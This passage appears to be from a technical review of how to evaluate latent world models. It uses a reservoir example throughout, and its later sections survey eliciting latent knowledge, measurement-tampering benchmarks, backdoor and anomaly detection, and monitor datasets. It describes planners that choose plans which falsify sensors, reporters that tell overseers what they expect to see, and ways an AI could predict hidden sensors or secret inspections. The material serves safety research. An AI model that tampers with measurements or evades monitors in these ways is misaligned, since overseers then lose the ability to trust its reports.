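Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a definition that covers both the representation and the forecasts. Let f be the true rule for the next state, f̂ the learned rule for the next representation, and r(s) the representation that the encoder produces when the state is s. The model is *faithful* if

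1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a, and
2. different states always have different representations.

Suppose an hour of pumping raises the level by 0.3 metres, and the encoder copies a gauge that reads 0.2 metres too high. When the true level is 40 metres, the encoder outputs 40.2, and a model that correctly forecasts the rise predicts 40.5. After the hour of pumping, the true level is 40.3, which the encoder also maps to 40.5. Both conditions hold, so the model is faithful despite its offset. A collapsed encoder that always outputs 7 satisfies the first condition if the forecast is always 7, but it violates the second.

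*Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) measures how well a model meets the first condition. The model encodes the start of an episode, then forecasts H steps using only the recorded actions. Meanwhile, the encoder processes the real observations up to step H. With ẑ for the forecast and z for the encoder's output, LRC is the share of the variance in z that the forecast explains:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

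The sums run over episodes, and z̄ is the average of z at step H. When z has several coordinates, those that vary more affect the score more. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon in a world without randomness, and a forecast no better than z̄ scores 0%.

The score depends on how much the state varies. In an earlier example, a small error in the learned filling rate put a two-day forecast off by 24 cm. If levels two days ahead have a standard deviation of 1 metre across episodes, LRC is 1 − 0.24², or 94%. If the standard deviation is 20 cm, the same error gives 1 − 1.2², or −44%.

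### High rewards and poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three models that learn in different ways:

- **DreamerV3** reconstructs its observations and learns from rewards.
- **TD-MPC2** learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct.
- **LeWM**, the LeJEPA-type model mentioned earlier, uses neither rewards nor reconstruction. A separate planner uses its forecasts to choose actions.

The simulated tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Their states consist of three, five and six numbers, respectively. A model that fails on these tasks is unlikely to forecast a more complicated world accurately, though success on them wouldn't show that a model could do so. In each environment, the researchers trained each model four times from images and four times from the true state. They measured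 LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per environment.

Models that earned high rewards often produced poor rollouts. In related tests by Schmidt and colleagues, TD-MPC2 earned between 744 and 911 of a possible 1,000 points on the three tasks, but its average LRC after one second was only 15.5%, compared with 52.3% for DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for a particular task lets models use shortcuts, or that the networks that choose actions compensate for bad forecasts. Both models had learned from their own attempts at the task, so some of the random test episodes may also have been unlike their training data.

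LeWM can't compensate in this way because its planner relies on the forecasts. On CartPole, the version trained from images had an LRC of 96.7% after ten steps, or a fifth of a second, but earned only 151 points, compared with 757 for the version trained from the true state. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps, so a high LRC at that horizon was weak evidence of how well the model could forecast the whole movement.

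The researchers also trained probes to find what was missing from z. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Errors were 0–7% for most positions and 3–22% for velocities, and models trained from images had much larger velocity errors than those trained from the true state.

A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one image at a time instead of three, the velocity error on CartPole rose to about 130%, worse than the control. Supplying the true velocities reduced the error to 1–2%. With three images, supplying them also raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%. It didn't help DreamerV3, and LeWM still couldn't swing up the pole.

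LeWM also sometimes failed when no information was missing. In another CartPole experiment, it received all five state variables after a fixed function had scrambled them without losing information. It solved the task when the function had one layer but not when it had two or three.

Training on longer forecasts helps. Schmidt and colleagues trained models on forecasts of up to 40 steps instead of one, and had them predict the change in z instead of its next value. LRC after one second rose to 96–98%. When working from images, their better version succeeded on the pendulum and Reacher but earned only 232 points on CartPole.

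### Failures that one score misses

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the learned model on CartPole with the true simulator and added noise to one part at a time to see which faults affect which scores.

| Noise added to | Form of z | Probes | LRC | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | True state | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Forecasts | Scrambled state | Nonlinear probe perfect, linear probe poor even without noise | Falls | Falls with LRC |
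| Encoder | True state plus the noise | Stay high | Collapses | Can stay high |

Probes didn't detect the noise in the forecasts because they test z at a single moment. With the noisy encoder, by contrast, LRC collapsed even though the agent could still do its task. The agent's planner replanned at every decision, so it didn't need long forecasts from one starting estimate.

LRC can also be high when z contains little information about the state. The encoder in the earlier example, which output only the weekly offset between two gauges, would score nearly 100% within a week, apart from noise, though its z would contain no information about the water. Schmidt and colleagues found something similar on CartPole. When they lengthened one model's training forecasts from one step to 40, its LRC rose from 0% to 88.9%, but the share of the state's variance that a nonlinear probe explained rose only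 from 38.4% to 38.9%.

They therefore added a retrieval test, in which the forecast must be closer to the correct future representation than to any of 512 others. The same model passed this test only 37% of the time. Retrieval penalizes representations that are too similar to tell apart, but an encoder could still pass by keeping irrelevant details that identify each episode. A probe for the state is needed to rule that out.

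### Applying the state to a new question

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the state when it learns something new. They had a trained model learn from a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the state, then examined its answers to other inputs. After repeating this with many datasets, they checked whether inputs with the same state got the same answers and whether inputs with different states usually got different ones.

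They applied this test to a 109-million-parameter transformer they had trained on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, clearly beating a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it was last seen. But when they trained it further on 100 small datasets based on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

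Next, they trained the model to predict the force of gravity on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search found the correct law every time when they applied it to a model that received the true state.

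Such a formula only summarizes wrong predictions, so it doesn't show what the transformer computes. The format of the data may also have hidden the force. The team rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values spanning 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, gravity changes a planet's weekly displacement by about one step from one week to the next, and by much less farther out. The team also tried unrounded coordinates, but these worked less well.

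Building physics into a model can help. In 2023 work cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues return to the transformer and ask why gravitational forces failed to emerge in it.

In the 2025 tests on Othello, models asked to reconstruct the board often made mistakes but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. They had originally been trained to predict legal moves, and different boards can allow the same moves, so they may have learned to distinguish boards only by which moves are legal. A reservoir model trained only to predict whether the pumps will run could similarly treat levels of 36 and 38 metres as the same if the pumps run at both. It would then fail to estimate how much water was left.

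*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) describes a related test of whether a video model follows a rule it has just been shown or the one common in its training data. The model first sees a video that demonstrates an unusual rule for how objects move. It then receives half a second of a new scene, which looks the same under both rules, and predicts the next five seconds. The rules lead to different outcomes once objects collide, so the prediction shows which one the model follows. The test uses an unusual rule because a model that had learned only the common one would pass on ordinary scenes.

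Transfer tests also depend on the choice of questions. If a test takes its state from gauges that all read one metre too high, a model with the same error will match the test's answer to every question.

### Conservation laws

We can use a conservation law to check a model without knowing the correct state at every step. Suppose the reservoir's north arm covers 0.6 square kilometres and its south arm 0.4, and water flows from north to south with no inflow or outflow. If the north arm falls by 10 cm, it loses 60,000 cubic metres, so the south arm must rise by 15 cm. If the model predicts a rise of only 12 cm, 12,000 cubic metres of water are unaccounted for.

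Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, uses this idea to calculate how long a forecast stays within a stated error. In its simplest form, the number of steps is

(allowed error − initial error) / largest error added per step

If the allowed error in the total volume is 12,000 cubic metres, the initial estimate is off by 2,000 and each step adds at most 500 to the error, the forecast stays within the limit for 20 steps.

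Wang calculates the conserved quantity from the decoded physical state, such as the position and momentum of a pendulum, because a model may have an internal number that stays constant while the true energy drifts. One common design builds in *symplectic structure*, a geometric property of frictionless motion, but this doesn't determine which quantity the model conserves. When the model received true positions and momenta for a planet's orbit, the design gave a guarantee of at least one step in all five runs, compared with none for an unconstrained model. The advantage disappeared when a pendulum model had to learn its own coordinates.

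A more flexible method worked better with learned coordinates. Wang trained the model to find a quantity that stayed constant, then checked how closely that quantity matched the true energy. This made the guaranteed forecasts about 1.3 times as long for a pendulum and 2.3 times as long for another simple oscillator. With images of a pendulum, nine of ten runs guaranteed a forecast of at least one step, compared with four of ten for the unconstrained model. These guarantees excluded up to 2.3% of the calibration points, where decoding was unstable. All the systems were small and the guaranteed forecasts were short.

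Wang never gives the model the true energy during training, but the test still requires the energy formula, a way to decode physical quantities and the true energy at the start. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched for a conserved quantity without any labels. Bao found a quantity that resembled energy in DreamerV3 models trained on videos of a frictionless pendulum, but nothing comparable in models trained on a pendulum with friction, where energy isn't conserved.

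This quantity drifted when the models made forecasts on their own. Holding it near its starting value reduced the forecast error in all three frictionless models, while random constraints usually increased the error. The comparison suggests that the quantity matters to the forecasts and is not just something a probe can read.

Obeying a conservation law is necessary but not sufficient. A model that predicts no change at all conserves energy and volume perfectly.

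### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. This test uses many forecasts together, so we learn little from it about any one of them. If the level is high on 10% of days, a model that gives a high level a probability of 10% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the days when the level will be high from the others.

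*Conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer introduced in 2005, turns any model's estimates into ranges with a guaranteed success rate. For the reservoir, it could work as follows:

1. Measure the true level by tape on 99 days that the model didn't use in training.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each day and sort the errors.
3. Take the 90th smallest error, for example 12 cm.
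4. On a new day, report the model's estimate plus or minus 12 cm.

If the new day is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that reordering the 100 days would not change the probabilities, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but a bad model's ranges will be wide.

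The guarantee also holds only on average. If 10% of days are flood days, the ranges could contain the true level on 95% of normal days but only 45% of flood days, and still contain it on 90% of all days.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change after calibration. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so a 90% range extends 16.4 cm either way. If winter storms double the standard deviation, the same range contains the true level only 59% of the time. If the standard deviation stays at 10 cm but a gauge slips and adds a bias of 20 cm, the range contains the true level 36% of the time. Later methods give more weight to calibration records that resemble the new conditions, but this requires knowing or estimating how the conditions changed.

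Corrupted calibration data can make the ranges too wide or too narrow. An attacker who puts huge errors into ten of the 99 records controls the 90th smallest error and can make the range as wide as they like. Copying the model's own estimates into the log as if they were tape measurements makes the range too narrow. If this happens for half the records, half the errors are zero and a supposed 90% range contains the true value only about 80% of the time.

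Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis*, try to remove corrupted entries before calibration. Their goal is to estimate ranges for the missing values in a table that also contains some corrupted entries. They split the observed entries into a training set and a calibration set. Robust PCA uses the training set to estimate the underlying pattern and identify entries that look corrupted. They then remove suspected entries from the calibration set and use the prediction errors on the remaining ones to set the ranges. They weight entries differently if some were more likely to be observed than others.

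The method doesn't assume any particular distribution for the noise, but it does assume that the table is approximately a low-rank pattern plus sparse corruption, and that each entry has its own nonzero chance of being observed, independently of the rest. A gauge that goes offline for a week violates independence, because its entries go missing together. The guaranteed success rate is an average over all the missing entries, so it may not hold for those during a flood.

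Trimming also works only if the program detects the corruption. In the earlier robust PCA example, a gauge that gave false readings every day stayed in the low-rank part, so its entries would stay in the calibration set too. If the program wrongly flags real but unusual readings as corrupt, it removes large errors that should have widened the ranges.

### Getting the true state

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used simulators because these supply the true state at every step. The street and planet experiments likewise relied on a known map and known laws. Nobody has a record of the true state of a real reservoir or atmosphere, and the tests that don't need one compare the model with its own observations. These tests can't detect a constant bias shared by all the gauges, because the later z that LRC uses as its target contains the same bias.

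A few independent measurements can fill part of this gap. If random errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm in the model's estimates and 5 cm in tape measurements, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 11.2 cm. Averaging four such differences reduces this to 5.6 cm, which is small enough to reveal a bias of 20 cm. Checks on random days easily miss errors that occur only in rare states such as floods, so the operator should also have tape measurements taken during storms.

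## Telling what is true from what the sensors will show

A tape measurement can show that the gauges are wrong, but only on days when somebody takes one. On other days the operator depends on the model, which can predict every gauge reading correctly without providing a usable estimate of the water level.

Suppose a program uses a world model to search for a pumping plan after which all five gauges will show a safe level. Some plans keep the water at a safe level. Others let it rise but interfere with the gauges so that they still show a safe level. The model correctly forecasts the same readings for both kinds of plan, so the forecast loss doesn't distinguish between them.

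The harder the goal, the more likely the search is to pick a plan that falsifies the readings. Suppose one possible plan in 10,000 falsifies all the gauge readings. If one plan in 100 really keeps the level safe, only about 1% of the plans with safe readings falsify them. In an extreme flood, when perhaps one plan in a million keeps the level safe, that share rises to about 99%. The program selects plans by their forecast readings, so it can pick one that falsifies them without any aim to deceive.

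### Two kinds of reporter

If a plan disables the gauges and a model correctly predicts that their readings will stay steady, the model probably represents somewhere in its internal values that the gauges are disabled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the task of getting such information out of a model *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is also the title of their report. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. Their example is a vault whose camera may show a diamond that is no longer there.

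The basic proposal is to train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the water below the rim?" from the predictor's internal values. It resembles a probe, except that its training answers come from people, who supply them only for cases simple enough to judge with confidence.

Two different reporters can fit these answers. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the water level and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted readings.

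| Case | True level | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All gauges correctly show a safe level | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| All gauges correctly show a high level | High | High | High |
| Someone falsifies two gauges, and people notice | High | High | High |
| Someone falsifies every gauge, and nobody notices | High | High | Safe |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, which people can't label correctly because they don't notice the falsification. Ten thousand correctly labelled examples of the other three kinds would therefore be no better than ten for telling the reporters apart. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If misleading readings cause people to mislabel 20 examples, the human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes, while the direct translator gets a higher loss for answering correctly.

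Nobody knows which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible situation in which training produces the wrong reporter. Their objections therefore show that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

### Better answers and held-out sensors

One remedy is to collect correct answers for cases that would mislead an observer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could deliberately interfere with the sensors and record what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gets these cases wrong, but training could instead produce one that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every known kind of interference. That reporter would get all of these cases right and fail only on kinds of interference that nobody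 had thought of.

AI assistants could help people understand more kinds of interference. But training a predictor may find regularities faster than the assistants can explain them to people. In the worst case, the best predictor uses variables that have no simple relation to anything people would call a water level.

Another remedy uses *held-out sensors*, whose readings the predictor never has to forecast. The operator installs a sixth gauge and shows its readings only to the people who label the reporter's examples. If the other five gauges read 40 metres and the sixth reads 44, the labellers notice a falsification they would otherwise have missed.

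In a later post, the Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter could also learn to predict the sixth gauge, then output what a person would conclude from all six. This takes little more computation than using five. The search would then favor plans that falsify the sixth gauge too.

A commenter on the post replied that operators control the training data, so they could train the planning system only on records from before they installed the new sensor. This works best for a system that learns from a fixed record. According to the post, an AI might detect the extra sensors or infer their positions from the operators' past behavior.

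The operator could also ask for the predicted reading of a gauge that doesn't exist, which an intruder couldn't find. But all the training examples come from real gauges, so the prediction for an imaginary one may be meaningless. Even a correct prediction could be useless, because an intruder who falsifies every gauge would have falsified that one too if it existed.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

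If the two reporters give the same answers in training, a penalty on how they compute those answers might still favor the direct translator. One could penalize complexity, since a simulator has to contain a model of a person's reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose simulating the operator takes a million parameters, and translation takes one parameter for every 100 internal variables of the predictor. The penalty favors the translator when the predictor has 10 million variables, because translation then takes only 100,000 parameters, but it favors the simulator when the predictor has a billion variables and translation takes 10 million parameters.

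Penalizing computation time has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues consider it more hopeful. The predictor has already done much of the computation needed to infer the state, and a translator can reuse it, while a simulator has to repeat the person's inference. The penalty works only if that inference takes long enough on the training examples.

One could also penalize a reporter for using values that the predictor computes late, such as the final readings. Suppose someone fixes the gauges at "safe" at ten o'clock, and the pumps run until noon. At ten, the operator is already certain to believe the level is safe, but the true level at noon is still unknown. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or the operator's belief would finish sooner with the wrong answer.

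Consistency penalties compare answers across cases. Suppose two plans falsify the gauges in nearly the same way, but in one of them a camera shows a loose cable. A simulator reports tampering only when the cable is visible, which looks suspicious when people compare the two cases. Christiano and colleagues object that a bad reporter might learn to give false answers that pass every comparison people can make. They don't know whether this would take more computation than answering truthfully, and they describe their objection as far from conclusive.

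Selecting for consistency may also favor the wrong reporter, because "what humans think" and "what is true" can both be perfectly consistent. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that "what humans think" may be the more prominent of the two in models that learned from human text or from measurements that were often false.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other researchers to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, gave 32 prizes, and had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers differ between worlds with identical sensor readings, since a simulator would give the same answer in all of them. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. If the readings leave a 10% chance of tampering,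 it could report tampering in a random tenth of the cases, which need not be the ones where tampering occurred.

Another proposal required answers to change smoothly. If someone slides a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, a simulator's answer jumps from "tampering" to "safe" once the movement fits between two frames, although the event has hardly changed. The objection is that a small change in the predictor's internal values can mean a large change in the world. For example, if those values work like sentences, inserting the word "not" changes them only slightly but reverses their meaning.

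### Looking for an unusual cause

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to detect whether a model's output has an unusual internal cause, without translating that cause into words. If the gauges agree because someone made them agree, a different part of the predictor's computation should explain the agreement than if they agree because they all measure the same water.

A program may not always be able to tell two such causes apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do some other numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Its factors are 3, 11 and 17, and it passes because subtracting one from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide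 560.

Someone who knew only this test and searched for a prime with some rare extra property might instead find one of the non-primes that pass it. Better tests can tell them apart, but there is no obvious way to derive a better test automatically from the first one. The post's author knew of no clear example of two distinct causes that no efficient program could distinguish, but he gave only about a 20% chance that a general theorem holds and is enough to rule out sensor tampering.

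If no efficient test exists for some kind of tampering, better training doesn't help, because there is nothing for the reporter to learn. Inspecting the predictor's internal values doesn't help either. The post suggests making the sensors so hard to falsify that doing the real task is easier, but this works only while the defenders stay ahead of new ways to tamper.

### The measurement tampering benchmarks

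In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets to study this problem experimentally. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer.

In the *trusted set*, every measurement matches the truth. The *untrusted set* includes some examples where all the measurements are positive but the true answer is negative. These are *fake positives*, while *real positives* are examples where the measurements and the true answer are all positive. The detector has to separate the two without access to the true answer for any untrusted example.

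One collection consists of short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" change the contents of a vault. The three measurements are of the contents' shine, hardness and printed description, and the true label is whether the diamond is still there. The collection has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives. The other collections contain stories about an AI with a profit target, edited texts, and computer programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

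The score, called an AUROC, is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher rating than a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For example, if three real positives have ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two fake ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the real one is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83.

Roger and colleagues compared their methods with two simple baselines, one trained only on the trusted set and one trained to predict the measurements on all the data. To set a ceiling on performance, they also trained models on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

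Their most successful method uses cases where tampering failed. When the measurements disagree, something has interfered with at least one of them. They train a probe to recognize these cases from the internal values of a network trained to predict the measurements, then use it to detect the same signs where all the measurements are positive.

This works best when tampering often fails. Suppose someone tries to falsify three gauges and succeeds with each one 80% of the time, independently. All three gauges are then false in 51% of attempts, and they disagree in 48%, which gives nearly as many failed attempts to learn from as successful ones. At a success rate of 99% per gauge, they disagree in only 3% of attempts.

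| Collection | Best methods against the baselines | Against the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods did much better | Conflicting accounts |
| Stories | Three methods did better | Conflicting accounts |
| Edited texts | The tampering probe did notably better | Clearly below |
| Program correctness | None did better | Far below |

Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no method came close to the ceiling on the first two collections, but in their discussion they write that some almost matched it. Their summary table supports the discussion for the diamonds and the results section for the stories. The methods' advantage over the baselines on these two collections is therefore clearer than their distance from the ceiling.

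On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted set had an AUROC well below 0.5, so they usually rated fake positives above real ones. Some feature that indicated a good result in the trusted examples indicated the opposite in the untrusted ones. The program collection was hard probably because the network's internal values contained less useful information. The network predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements.

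The examples were artificial, and the tampering in them was written in advance. No system was searching for tampering that the detectors would miss. A planner would do this if the operator rejected every plan a detector flagged.

### What later work improved

Later work has had more success with deliberately planted faults than with the general problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Linear probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, so a model can still represent the correct answer while giving a false one.

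*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many anomaly detectors on models of this kind. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The paper concludes that the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use. Part of the difficulty is that current tools can identify which features are active in a network, but not which mechanisms are (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

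In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) slightly change the network's parameters many times instead of examining its internal values. They record how each change affects the loss on some trusted examples and on the new one. These losses rise and fall together if the network handles the new example in the usual way, but the correlation is weaker if a backdoor produced the answer, because the backdoor depends on other parameters.

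This method beat earlier ones on backdoors in image models, with an average defense rating of 0.93 against 0.83 for the next best. On backdoored language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even on models altered to defeat detectors based on internal values. Keenan and colleagues argue that it succeeds because a hidden mechanism has to avoid the parameters that normal behavior depends on, or it would disrupt that behavior. This argument may not apply to tampering that a world model has learned to predict, since predicting a falsified gauge reading could use many of the same parameters as predicting an accurate one. Keenan and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for anomalies other than backdoors.

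Asking the model directly works surprisingly well. In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models asked to classify their own statements could identify the false ones with an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which asked a version of the model trained for honesty, reached 0.88, while probes for truth did worse. The tests used statements that contradict something the model can otherwise answer correctly, and such a contradiction is easier to establish than whether a predictor represents a hidden fact about the world.

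Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator's weaknesses to each training example. When they use the trained model, they replace that description with one of a better evaluator than any in training. For the reservoir, the label "from someone who saw only the gauges" would become "from someone who inspected the dam".

In one test, a model judged other people's answers to one-digit additions, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. The model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after ordinary training and 21.6% with the descriptions. The method worked in six of the nine runs behind that average and failed in the other three. The trainers could also describe the evaluator's fault exactly, which they couldn't do for an unknown kind of tampering.

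Test data have become more realistic too. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, released 7,179 of them so others can measure how accurately monitors detect problem behavior. Because people had to label the transcripts, the dataset can't directly test whether monitors detect behavior that people would fail to recognize.

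### Evidence from outside the data stream

A physical inspection can settle which reporter is right. If someone measures the level with a tape and finds 44 metres where the gauges show 40, the direct translator was right and the human simulator wrong. Even a weak detector makes inspections more productive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans falsify the gauges, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags about 58 plans, 9 of which falsify the gauges, so a flagged plan is about 15 times as likely to do so as one picked at random.

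Inspection usually comes after the plan has run, which may be too late in a flood. Inspectors should choose their dates at random and keep them secret, because a planner that can predict an inspection can find plans that look right on that day. If the tape measurement goes into the same database as the gauge readings, an intruder who controls the database can change both before the operator sees them.

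An operator can also test the sensors by deliberately making a known change and checking whether the readings respond. If opening a valve should lower the water by 10 cm, a gauge that someone has fixed at one value won't show the drop. Like watermarking, which uses secret changes, this test misses false readings that still rise and fall with the true ones. ARC considers the extreme case, in which the tampering reproduces the expected result of every experiment.

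If an AI designs the experiment, the experiment could itself produce alarming evidence when nothing was wrong. One possible fix is to call a situation suspicious only if an experiment can reveal a problem in fewer steps than it would take to fake one. ARC objects that thorough tampering also takes longer to undo. In its example, a tamperer who spends 10N + 100 steps can make the truth take N steps to reveal. If faking a problem from scratch takes 100 steps, a tamperer who spends 2,100 makes the truth take 200 to reveal, so a reservoir with falsified readings looks safer than one with accurate readings.

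A small trusted sample can show which of two otherwise symmetrical accounts is true. *ProLoc* (2024) verifies where devices were from records of which ones came near each other. In its simulated attacks, an attacker corrupts up to 1% of the real devices and invents a fictitious world as large as the real one. The records alone can't show which world is real, but if a few devices are trusted, trust spreads from them through the recorded encounters, and honest devices score more than ten times as high as the attacker's. This works because only the corrupted devices connect the two worlds. Similarly, a trusted gauge in the north arm is of little use for checking the south arm if no water flows between them.

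A trusted sample is much less useful when the untrusted cases are of a different kind. In 2026, Anthropic trained lie detectors on half of the types of lies it had collected. The detectors' AUROC reached 0.95 on those types but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Semi-verified learning avoids this problem by checking randomly chosen facts, but in ELK the trusted cases are the ones people find easy.

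Suppose people can confidently judge 950 of 1,000 pumping plans, and the reporter is right about all 950. It could still be wrong about every one of the other 50, so random inspections should concentrate on those. If five of the 50 plans falsify the gauges, inspecting 20 of the 50 at random has a 93% chance of catching at least one, provided the inspectors can reach the water and know how to measure it.
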